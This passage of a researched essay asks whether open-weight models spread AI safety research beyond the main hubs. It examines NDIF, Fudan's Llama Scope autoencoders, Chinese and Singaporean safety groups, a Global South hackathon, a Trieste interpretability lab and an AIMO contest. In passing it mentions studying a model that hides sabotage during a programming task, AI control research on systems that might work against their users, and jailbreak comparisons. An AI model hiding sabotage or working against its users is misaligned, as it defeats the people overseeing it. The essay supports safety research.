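On an ordinary research cluster, each user reserves machines and loads a separate copy of the model, which takes longer for larger models. NDIF's users share one loaded copy, and a request may take less than a second. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested activation patching on models with up to 66 billion parameters. The shared server saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, the delay in communicating with the server outweighed the benefit.

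By 2021, Anthropic had a private tool for similar experiments, called Garçon, so its employees could examine large models remotely about three years before Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described NDIF. NDIF offers outsiders similar access, but only to open-weight models, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't let it host their private ones.

### Who can use NDIF

NDIF's pages are inconsistent about who may use it. *The Fabric* says that people anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware, but that the NSF-funded machines are for educational and research users "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator". *Get Started* invites readers to register for a free key, describes all the models as open for public use, and mentions no restriction by country. The restriction in *The Fabric* appears in a sentence about what "will be available", so it could be an old plan or a rule that NDIF has yet to enforce.

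NDIF's funder and its computing partner both describe it as a national service. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 progress report on a programme that provides computing for American AI research, NSF expects NDIF to give "U.S. researchers" new insight into language models. In *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the director of NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre that runs the machines, speaks of serving researchers across the country.

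American rules may also exclude some foreign researchers. In October 2025, ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that gives researchers time on American supercomputers, barred users associated with organisations on several US government lists (ACCESS, 2025). One of them, the export-control list, includes some Chinese universities. ACCESS and NDIF are both partners of the Illinois centre, but it isn't clear that this rule applies to someone who only sends experiments to NDIF.

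Public figures on use are vague. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports "100+" universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, though people can cite a tool without using it. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, a home page that survives in a June 2026 copy, mentions more than 110 published papers by researchers worldwide who used NDIF or NNsight. Some of those researchers may have run NNsight on their own machines instead of the shared server. Neither page gives the number of people who use the server or the countries they work in.

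The server is also fairly small for a national service. The same copy of the home page lists eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and 24 older A40s. Together, the H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory (141 GB each), which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 810 GB, but not for DeepSeek R1 alongside it. The page marks these two models as "warm" and the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as "hot", so NDIF presumably keeps the smaller ones loaded and loads the larger ones on request. If thousands of researchers abroad signed up, they would have to share these machines with American users.

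### Does an American service widen access abroad?

NDIF probably widens access within the United States. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs it, and NDIF has built its user community with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. A researcher in Kansas can use it to examine a model too large for any local machine. Data grouped by country would not show this wider access.

The effect abroad depends on which of NDIF's pages is right. If the service requires an American affiliation or collaborator, the student in Nairobi first has to find an American who will work with her. That is much easier for people who have a former supervisor or classmate in the United States, and open weights were supposed to make such contacts less important. Under full counting, Kenya would still be credited with a paper, even though the project had depended on an American partner.

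If anyone can register for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a researcher needs only a laptop and an internet connection to use it. That would be a large improvement, but the National Science Foundation could still cut the funding or change the rules, and she could lose access in the middle of a project, which is not a risk with a model she has downloaded.

NDIF's software may spread more easily than its computing time. Its developers publish the code for both the server and NNsight, so people in other countries can build their own versions. Heithoff and colleagues did this as part of a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, a small German institution, with advice from NDIF's team in Boston. They argued that Europe had no equivalent service.

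The pilot ran for about six weeks in May and June 2025, with 16 researchers chosen from 29 applicants. They came from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. Daily requests to the server peaked at more than 700 by late June. Few participants gave feedback, but all who did wanted to keep using the server. About half of those who estimated how much time they had saved said 10–30%, a third said 30–50%, and one person gave a higher figure. These proportions are consistent with a group of only six people.

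The pilot shows that a small university outside the hubs can run such a service, but it is weak evidence that these services bring new people into the field. Heithoff and colleagues recruited people who were already active in interpretability, chose them partly for their expertise, and required an affiliation with a European country. The student in Nairobi would not have qualified, and she might not qualify for NDIF's machines either. Governments and universities usually pay for shared computing to help their own researchers, so countries that already have research funding and technical staff are the most likely to build it.

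### Can researchers manage with small models?

The shortage of hardware matters less if safety researchers don't need the largest models. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample could probably run on one GPU or a small cluster. Researchers can also develop a method locally on a small model and later run the same code on a large one, as NDIF recommends.

The German pilot provides a rare test because its participants could use a model with 70 billion parameters for free. They used it only occasionally and mostly chose the server's 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 or the model with 8 billion. They often asked Heithoff and colleagues to add compact models from the Qwen and Gemma families, though some also wanted larger ones. This suggests that many interpretability researchers use small models by choice, and that the gap in the 2024 survey isn't due only to poor access.

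The participants may have had practical reasons to avoid the largest model. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. They had only six weeks, so it made sense to use a model that responded quickly and that earlier papers had described in detail. Sixteen participants are also too few to represent the field.

Small models are a poor substitute when the behaviour of interest requires a capable model. To study how a model might hide sabotage during a day-long programming task, a researcher needs a model that can do the task. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that many capabilities appear only in the largest models. This is disputed, including in a paper they cite, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" by Schaeffer and colleagues. But even if abilities improve gradually with size, an explanation that holds for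 a model with 8 billion parameters may fail for one with 400 billion, and checking this requires running the larger model.

Hardware probably affects which project a newcomer chooses more than whether she can start one. The student in Nairobi could do a first interpretability project on a model with 8 billion parameters using one GPU, which she could rent, use at her university or borrow at a training event. If a reviewer asks whether her result also holds for the largest models, she will need access to a shared service or a co-author at an institution with the hardware, and that institution is quite likely to be in the United States or China.

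## Universities in China and Singapore

Universities in China and Singapore had strong AI departments before LLaMA came out. They are therefore the most likely sites of new safety centres, but also the places where it is hardest to attribute safety research to open weights, because researchers there had other ways to enter the field. One useful case is a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, whose main project in 2024 depended on a model that Meta had trained.

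### What the Fudan team built

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) released 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. A single number in a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

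Let *x* be the 4,096 numbers that one layer of Llama produces for one token. The autoencoder computes

*f* = TopK(ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)), and then *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

where *W* and *V* are tables of adjustable numbers, and *b* and *c* are adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The training process adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. In Llama Scope, *f* has about 32,000 or 131,000 entries and *K* is 50, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations from a tiny fraction of its features.

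Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. In one of the larger autoencoders, the Fudan team found a feature that responded only to Brexit. The closest match in the smaller version responded to historical movements in general.

The team trained 256 autoencoders, two sizes at each of four positions in Llama's 32 layers. Together they have about 172 billion parameters, 21 times as many as Llama itself. Anyone can download the autoencoders and the code.

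The autoencoders seem to work reasonably well. They matched or exceeded an older design's reconstruction quality with about 50 active features instead of 150. Although the team trained them on the original Llama, they also worked on the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. People who checked a sample of the features could not make sense of about 10% of them. The team used GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, to describe and score features automatically, so even this project didn't rely entirely on open-weight models.

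### What the companies had done before

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already trained sparse autoencoders on large language models. He and colleagues compare their own work with three of these projects:

| Project | Model studied | Weights public | Layers covered | Features per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (Fudan) | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
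| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Yes | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Scaling Monosemanticity (Anthropic) | Claude 3 Sonnet | No | One, in the middle | 1 million to 34 million |
| GPT-4 autoencoders (OpenAI) | GPT-4 | No | One, late in the model | 128,000 to 16 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI trained much larger autoencoders than Llama Scope's, but these are of little use to outsiders, who can't record the underlying models' activations. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, the closest precedent for Llama Scope, appeared about two months earlier and covered the same four positions in every layer.

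The Fudan team adapted a method from the hubs to another open model and made some improvements to the training. The team was skilled enough to apply a published technique quickly, which puts it in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Its work extended interpretability research to a new place but did not start a new line of research.

### One graphics processor, or many

The Fudan team's most useful contribution for newcomers may be a way to train autoencoders that needs less storage. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activations at one position take up about 8,000. Anthropic and Google DeepMind saved activations to disk before training, which requires about 2 terabytes of storage and a very fast connection to it. The Fudan team instead has Llama fill a temporary store with activations, trains the autoencoder on half of them in random order, and then has Llama refill the store.

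He and colleagues write that this method can train autoencoders on a model with 8 billion parameters using a single Nvidia A100. That is plausible, because Llama takes up 16 GB and one of the larger autoencoders needs about 9 GB for its weights, gradients and running averages, at two bytes per number. The drawback is that the computer must regenerate the same activations for each autoencoder trained at the same position.

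A single processor can train one autoencoder, but training all 256 takes much more computing. The team spread its larger autoencoders over several processors and doesn't report the total computing time. Repeating the whole project would probably require a university cluster and a lot of time.

People who download the autoencoders don't need to train their own. The student in Nairobi could load Llama and one of the smaller autoencoders in about 17 GB of memory, which fits on one good graphics processor, and start examining features the same day. Open weights can widen the field indirectly this way, with a well-equipped group in Shanghai training the autoencoders and people with less hardware building on them. How much the field has actually widened depends on who downloaded the autoencoders and what they published, which can't be determined from a count of Fudan's papers.

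### Did Llama bring the team into interpretability?

Before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, members of the team had already written at least two interpretability papers, which He and colleagues cite. In February 2024 they studied Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and in May they published a method for tracing the steps of a model's computation. Llama 3.1 gave them a bigger and more realistic model to study, but it can't be the reason they took up the subject. Earlier open models might be the reason. Both papers appeared at least a year after the first LLaMA, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

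Xipeng Qiu, the last author listed on Llama Scope, was already a language-model researcher. He had co-written a test of how well language models handle long documents, and the team reused the test's texts to check the autoencoders.

The team could probably have obtained a capable model's weights from colleagues in the same city instead of from Meta. Two of its members also list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has its own family of language models, InternLM. The team chose Llama because researchers everywhere use it, and because it wanted its autoencoders to become a "common language" for the field. In this case, the main benefit of open weights was probably that they gave researchers a shared model to study, rather than that they gave the team access to a capable one.

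Fudan still counts as a new entrant under the definition used here, because language researchers who take up interpretability are new to safety research even if their department is decades old. But this background weakens the claim that they needed open weights to make the move.

### Twenty-eight authors and no hub

Xuanjing Huang, another author of Llama Scope, also worked on a 2026 survey with people in several countries. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, review how researchers find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and then alter them. The survey has 28 authors at 15 institutions:

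| Place | Authors | Institutions | Share of authorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 9 | 4 | 32% |
| Hong Kong | 7 | 2 | 25% |
| Germany | 6 | 4 | 21% |
| United States | 4 | 4 | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 7% |

If Hong Kong counts as part of China, full counting credits each of four countries with one paper. Fractional counting by country gives China a quarter of the credit, and counting by author gives it 57%. The 57% figure seems the most accurate, because the two lead authors and both corresponding authors work in Hong Kong or Shanghai.

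Full counting would also credit the survey to the United States and Britain, the two countries with the main hubs, but no author lists an institution in the Bay Area or London. The American institutions are Dartmouth, Michigan, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Microsoft, and the British one is Manchester. The Microsoft author gives no office and could work anywhere. The survey is good evidence of interpretability research outside the hubs, but data by country would not show this.

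The published version lists Sophia Ananiadou at Dartmouth, while the January preprint by Zhang and colleagues lists her at Manchester. The preprint is almost certainly right, since the two universities have adjacent numbers in the affiliation list and the published version probably used the wrong one. The table above follows the preprint. A database that copied the published version would undercount Britain's share of the authorships by half.

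The survey also shows why interpretability papers are an imperfect measure of safety research. Zhang and colleagues want to make interpretability a practical set of tools for improving models' alignment, capability and efficiency. The preprint's outline lists about 150 references under eight applications, and only 28 of them are under safety and reliability. The rest cover topics such as reasoning, translation and faster responses. Open weights make this research possible, because all the techniques for locating a behaviour need access to a model's internals, but much of it would be hard to call safety research.

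### Counting the Chinese groups

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the subject. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. It listed 11 key research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Output has grown considerably since then, so the number of such groups is probably higher today.

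Concordia highlights topics such as making language models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for signs of power-seeking or self-awareness. These topics are much closer to what people in Berkeley or London mean by AI safety than ETO's category is. At 15 papers a month, China would produce about 180 a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,100 articles estimated from ETO's data for 2024.

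Other Chinese definitions of safety are broader in a different way. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese institutions that resemble the British and American government safety institutes, describes a testing platform at CAICT, a think tank within China's industry ministry. The platform checks AI outputs for gender bias and violent content, but also for "public order and morality". Counting this as safety research would make China's total larger and much harder to compare with other countries' totals.

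Concordia's monthly count rose from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is almost four times the 2024 average. Both figures cover single months, which conference deadlines can easily distort, and Concordia may have changed its search in the meantime.

Even taken at face value, this growth may not have increased China's share of the field. From early 2024 to June 2025, the Chinese count grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different literatures, but it suggests that Chinese research on frontier safety grew about as fast as the field as a whole.

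### Money, universities and the state

China is a good test of whether downloadable models are enough to create new safety groups. Its researchers can use Llama as well as Qwen and DeepSeek, and many do. If lack of access had been the main obstacle, small independent groups should have appeared there as they have around Berkeley.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main constraint on AI safety work in China is a lack of resources, not ideology. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had no obvious way to do so outside poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. The article says independent safety organisations have "basically no money", and estimates that Western donors spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety.

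Part of the reason is a 2016 Chinese law that requires foreign nonprofits to register an office with the authorities or work through an approved Chinese partner. An American foundation that funds a newcomer's first year of research in California would find it hard to do the same in Shanghai. In the years after the law, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it within China, according to research cited by ChinaTalk. Chinese donors mostly give to established causes such as health and education.

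The absence of independent groups shows that free access to very good models is not enough for such groups to form. It doesn't prove that open weights had no effect, because these laws would restrict independent groups no matter which models they could download.

Safety research in China has grown mainly inside existing institutions. The government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. It has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own language models. EconoTimes describes China's safety groups as concentrated at universities.

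Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news article on an index of AI research, reports that universities and public institutes still form the backbone of Chinese AI research, while company researchers are more widely involved in the United States. It also reports that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on popular topics. Interpretability and language-model safety have become popular worldwide, so some Chinese groups would probably have taken them up even without open-weight models.

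The local governments of Shanghai and Beijing set up AI safety and governance laboratories in July and September 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, though Concordia AI had seen no further news of the Shanghai laboratory by the end of the year. Another government initiative, the China AI Safety and Development Association, followed in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. According to ChinaTalk, the association is a network of people who already had jobs at places such as Tsinghua University, and it has no budget or staff of its own.

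These dates also make it hard to credit DeepSeek with starting the government's interest, because the two city laboratories opened several months before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The association launched one month after the release. R1 may have made officials take the risks of Chinese models more seriously, and the Carnegie Endowment dates both a stronger push for AI and more concrete talk of catastrophic risks to the period after R1's release.

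Robustness research has an even longer history in China. Assuming steady growth, ETO's total and growth rate for adversarial machine learning imply that Chinese researchers published about 1,000 articles on attacks and defences in 2019, four years before LLaMA. Researchers who had spent years fooling image classifiers could turn to language models when these became the more interesting target. Open weights made the switch easier because gradient-based methods need them. This evidence suggests that open weights probably affected what many Chinese safety researchers study more than the number of researchers.

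One could check whether open weights created new researchers or redirected existing ones by looking at what members of the 11 key groups published before 2023. If most had worked on adversarial examples or language technology, open weights would have redirected them. Groups whose members had published nothing on AI would be much better evidence that open weights create researchers.

### Singapore

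Nanyang Technological University has an author on 75 of Singapore's 165 highly cited safety articles from 2019 to 2024 (45%). Many of the other 90 could have authors from the National University of Singapore, its main local rival.

Seventy-five articles over six years is a small number, about 12 a year, which a few professors with large groups could produce. Such a centre could therefore appear or shrink quickly as a university hired or lost a few people. ETO also defines safety broadly, so some of the 75 articles may be about fairness or explainability.

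Researchers in Singapore use open models in ways that need the weights, since they appear on 5% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample. This makes it unlikely that researchers there lack the skills or hardware to use open models. However, the papers come from every field, so they don't show that safety groups in Singapore depend on open weights.

Singapore was already among the ten leading countries for language-model papers in 2019, well before LLaMA. If Xia and colleagues are right that open models helped universities such as Nanyang catch up with Google, those models could well have raised Nanyang's safety output too, but they would have strengthened an existing centre rather than created a new one.

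Singapore's government has also tried to make the country a meeting place for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appears on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, proposes an international research agenda. Its topics include the risk of losing control of AI systems, secure facilities for testing them, and ways to verify that a system works as specified. Some of this research would benefit from open weights, but Singapore's role in setting the agenda owes more to diplomacy and public money than to open-weight models.

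## New groups in places with little earlier safety research

Fudan and Nanyang had professors, students and hardware before Meta released its first Llama model. If access to models was the main obstacle to safety research, new groups should also have appeared in places without those advantages, such as Bogotá, Mérida and Lusaka.

A group counts as a centre in this section if it has published safety research for several years and people who trained there now publish from it themselves. This excludes isolated professors and training programmes whose graduates all leave. A single paper is only early evidence of a centre, because its author may have moved to somewhere like Berkeley by the time it comes out.

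### Two hundred reports in a weekend

Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships, held the Global South AI Safety Hackathon on 19–21 June 2026 with local partners in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance, and they submitted 216. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, lists the results for all 17 cities with a physical venue. Grouped by country, they look like this:

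| Country | Cities | Reports | Reports in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | New Delhi, Bengaluru | 35 | 4 |
| South Africa | Cape Town, Johannesburg | 23 | 5 |
| Vietnam | Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi, Da Nang | 17 | 6 |
| Mexico | Mérida, Guadalajara | 14 | 1 |
| Colombia | Bogotá | 11 | 6 |
| Brazil | São Paulo, Florianópolis | 8 | 4 |
| Argentina | Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 |
| Bolivia | Santa Cruz | 5 | 0 |
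| Zambia | Lusaka | 4 | 0 |
| Zimbabwe | Harare | 4 | 1 |
| Tanzania | Dodoma | 1 | 0 |

These cities account for 129 of the 216 reports, and most of the others presumably came from online participants. The country figures are therefore too low. Colombia produced 17 reports in all, and AI Safety México, which ran the two Mexican venues, counts 19 for Mexico. Nairobi had no venue, so the student there would have had to join online.

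Apart doesn't seem to have published a participant total, but local figures allow a rough estimate. In Bogotá, 25 people wrote 11 reports, and in Mexico, 65 people wrote 19. At those rates, the 216 reports would have come from about 490 to 740 people.

Most of the participants were probably new to the field. None of those in Mexico had done or published AI safety research before. In Bogotá, 2 of the 13 people who answered a pre-event survey had published on AI safety, and 9 had at most taken a course or read about it. This counts as entry in the sense used here, which the GitHub data on LLaMA could not show. But the projects were done in a weekend, and few of the reports have been peer reviewed.

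### What the newcomers needed

Judging by their titles and short descriptions, only a minority of the known projects depended on open weights. The clearest case is a report from Bogotá on why refusal directions weaken when a model works as an agent. Refusal directions are patterns in a model's activations that accompany its refusal to do something harmful, and the team could not have studied them through an ordinary API.

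One of the two winning Bogotá reports, by contrast, was a dataset of attacks by armed groups using modified commercial drones. Teams in Mexico tested models on regional slang, tried to reduce errors in legal answers and wrote a guide to auditing AI systems. The researchers could have done most of this work just as well with a paid account for a closed model.

At least one report has since become a full paper. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compares the safety of twelve models, ten of them open-weight. Pal had no outside funding for the work and ran the six smallest models on a free graphics processor from Google Colab, a service that lends computing time through a web browser. Compressing each weight to half a byte made this possible, since the largest of the six, with 7 billion parameters, then needs only about 3.5 GB for its weights.

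The four largest open models, one with 671 billion parameters, were far too big for that processor. Pal reached them through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to whoever hosts the model. OpenRouter charged about $0.10 per million tokens for one small model, so Pal describes the study as low-cost rather than free. Pal also thanks the organisers for access to computing.

Most of the study needed only prompts, but it included a small analysis of activations, which Pal calls suggestive, in two models with 0.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Open weights also helped with the prompting, because independent companies could host the models and Pal could run the small ones for free. Closed models were less dependable. Pal couldn't use Gemini 2.5 Pro through a connection in Berlin because Google doesn't offer its free tier there.

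Pal gives no employer or country, only the label "Independent Researcher", so a count by affiliation would leave the paper out.

Access to computing evidently varied between participants. The Bogotá venue had unreliable internet and no credits for APIs or graphics processors, so people used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing. The organisers did spend about $330 on AI tools, mainly subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex, two closed products that did much to bring newcomers to the event by helping to build a website and find applicants.

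Guidance was harder to arrange than access to models. AI Safety México found on the first day that many participants expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question. In Bogotá, technical teams complained that the mentors in the room mostly knew about governance, while the strongest technical mentors were online. Gelves explains that Colombia's best technical safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad.

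Gelves, a political scientist who organised the event in his spare time, thinks the limit was organisers' time rather than talent or money. He had 179 applicants for about 40 places, and the weekend cost only $104 per participant, but it was nobody's job to keep people working afterwards. However, he also asks for funding to do this work full-time, which suggests that money was part of the problem.

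### From events to groups

A hackathon can lead to a research group, but that takes longer than a few months. Of the 16 Bogotá participants who answered a later survey, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety and 9 were continuing their project or starting related work. Gelves advises caution about the figure of 14. People who have just enjoyed a weekend together are likely to be optimistic about what they'll do next, and those who left early probably didn't respond.

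Gelves encourages participants to take online courses and attend a conference in New York. He is also discussing a research group in Bogotá on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their users. If that group forms and publishes, the hackathon will have helped establish safety research where its participants live. The MATS fellowship isn't designed to do that, since it brings most of its fellows to Berkeley.

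Apart has also accepted one of the Mexican projects into its fellowship. The project is about how a middle-sized power could regulate AI to protect its sovereignty. It continues the work of new researchers in Mexico, but it is a weak example of what open weights make possible.

Cape Town has a more established organisation, AI Safety South Africa. It hosted the hackathon's venue in the city, according to its announcement, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. It had also run a research fellowship with the University of Cape Town on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together and avoid conflict.

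The local organisation ran most of that programme, but outside partners supplied much of what it needed. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation supplied money and research oversight, two other funds contributed, and the cloud company Lambda provided graphics processors. Without these partners, the fellows could presumably still have downloaded models, but they would have had a harder time finding supervision, a stipend and the hardware to run them.

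India had the most reports at the hackathon but only four in the top fifth. ETO's data shows a similar pattern, with many safety articles from India but few highly cited ones. But India has local hosts who could build on the event. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited people to the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, and Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* listed 81 sign-ups for Bengaluru. Attendance was probably lower, since only about 60% of those who registered in Mexico turned up.

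Gelves's model for Bogotá is BAISH, a group in Buenos Aires that he describes as a self-sustaining way for talented people to start careers in AI safety. Success of that kind would make Argentina a source of researchers, but Buenos Aires would become a research centre only if enough of them stayed to supervise new researchers.

Public evidence about these groups mostly concerns events, participants and funding, so none can yet be called a centre of interpretability or robustness research. Some may have papers that are hard to trace because the authors published under a university affiliation or as independents. The groups are also young, and even a very good one would need several years to show that its trainees keep publishing.

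### An interpretability group in Trieste

The Laboratory of Data Engineering (LADE) in Trieste, in north-eastern Italy, is part of Area Science Park, a public research organisation. According to Area Science Park's *LADE*, it manages and analyses data from the park's genomics and microscopy laboratories and also does AI research. It runs ORFEO (Open Research Facility for Epigenomics and Other), a data centre that the park set up in 2020 for the life sciences. The laboratory's AI research includes interpretability.

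The group's approach reflects its members' training in mathematics and physics. *Geometry, Topology and Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Scale AI Models*, by Ansuini, Basile and colleagues, describes several studies based on intrinsic dimension. Each layer of a model represents a piece of text as a point with thousands of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of variables that can describe their arrangement. For example, points on a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any of them.

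The group uses changes in this number from layer to layer to help find where a model starts to organise text by meaning. In one study, the researchers compared two ways of getting a model to answer multiple-choice exam questions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model grouped the questions by subject in its early layers, while fine-tuning made it separate the possible answers more sharply in its later layers.

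Other studies look for the parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a picture contradicts something the model learned in training. The team traced the outcome to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. They could make the model rely more on the picture or more on its earlier knowledge by altering those heads.

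The group has published regularly since 2023. These are some of its papers at leading conferences:

| Year | Conference | Lead author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Valeriani | Geometry of a model's layers |
| 2024 | ACL | Ortu | Competition between facts and false statements |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Doimo | Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning |
| 2025 | ICLR | Cheng | Layers where abstraction emerges |
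| 2025 | ICML | Gardinazzi | Topology of language models |
| 2025 | NeurIPS | Basile | Specialised attention heads |
| 2026 | ACL | Ortu | Conflicts between pictures and knowledge |

The published version of *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* appeared in 2026 at ACL, the main conference on language technology. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies the same kind of conflict, already cites it.

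All the lead authors in the table except Cheng are on Area Science Park's published staff list, so most of the people who started this work have stayed. One successor, Francesco Ortu, studied mathematics in Rome and then wrote a master's thesis on interpretability at the University of Trieste, supervised by LADE's coordinator, Alberto Cazzaniga. He then joined the laboratory as a researcher, according to Area Science Park's *Ortu Francesco*. Yuri Gardinazzi came from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and began a doctorate in November 2023, according to his research group's *people* page.

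Stable jobs make this easier. Emanuele Panizon, previously at a physics institute in the same city, has held a permanent post at the laboratory since 2024, according to Area Science Park's *Emanuele Panizon*. Diego Doimo also teaches language processing at the university, according to Area Science Park's *Diego Doimo*, so the group can meet students before they choose a thesis.

Much of the money came from budgets for purposes other than AI safety. Two medical diagnosis projects, one for rare diseases, supported Ortu, Doimo and Cazzaniga's study of pictures and knowledge. Cazzaniga also had a grant from Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. No AI safety funder appears in the acknowledgements.

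The group's computing is local too. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* and *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), the paper on specialised attention heads, both acknowledge ORFEO and its technical staff. In October 2025, ORFEO announced a €3 million upgrade with 24 new graphics processors (Area Science Park, *More Power for ORFEO*, 2025). Researchers share the new processors with other laboratories and companies.

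The group needed open weights for its work on large language models because it measures and alters their activations. It might well have taken up interpretability without open weights, though. The 2023 paper also applied its geometric method to proteins, and another study examined networks trained with an unusual learning algorithm, which didn't require another developer's model. Without open weights, the group would probably still have studied neural networks in Trieste, but its papers would have been about proteins, microscope images and models it had trained itself.

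Trieste also had well-known physics institutes before this work began, so it was an unusually good place to start, even though it is outside the hubs.

### A competition led from Tokyo

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a series of competitions in which teams build AI systems to solve very hard school mathematics problems. More than 4,000 teams entered the 2026 edition. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a new contest that uses some of the best systems. Participants have to predict, partly from a model's internals, whether its correct answer comes from reliable reasoning or from a shortcut that happens to work.

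The organisers rewrite each problem as a template. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a certain segment. Its template replaces the three numbers with variables, and a short program calculates the right answer for any suitable values. The organisers can then create as many versions as they like and test whether a model still solves them.

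Let *X* be a problem, *M* a model that solves it and Δ a kind of change to the problem. A participant's system *S* has to predict

*S*(*X*, *M*, Δ) = 0 if *M* fails on most of the changed versions of *X*, and 1 otherwise.

Running 150 training problems and 30 final test problems on at least eight models gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier using the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and one using signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the second method may not be better than the first.

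The contest depends on open weights in practice, because using closed models would have required a company to let outsiders inspect its systems. The model in this trial, which DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen3, was among the three highest-ranked in the 2026 olympiad.

It also needed mathematicians to write the templates, unpublished problems from the olympiad's organisers and a great deal of computing. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on an H200 graphics processor, equal to running eight processors for 52 days. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have a separate track, and the organisers run the final test on their own machines. Funding came from the European Union, partly through a recovery plan for Slovakia.

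This could help newcomers more than a free download, because the organisers supply a well-defined question, working code and hardware. But they still have to hear about the contest and know enough to write a convincing application. Štefánik and colleagues planned to advertise it on social media, through their own research networks and at workshops on interpretability and language technology, where most attendees already work in the field. They expected 20 to 40 good entries. The final ranking is due in December 2026, so it is too early to say who took part or where they work.

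Two of the 18 organisers list both University College London and the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, where Michal Štefánik leads the project. Others work in Munich, Tübingen, Mainz, Oxford and Fuzhou. Five list universities or institutes in the Czech Republic or Slovakia, three of them at Masaryk University in Brno.

Štefánik did his doctorate at Masaryk before moving to Helsinki and then Tokyo. All three Masaryk organisers, a doctoral student and two student researchers, have since written interpretability papers with him, and one has visited his institute. Affiliation data would show only that the field had gained a researcher in Japan, but Brno still has a group of younger researchers who publish. It could become a centre if they stay and take on their own students.
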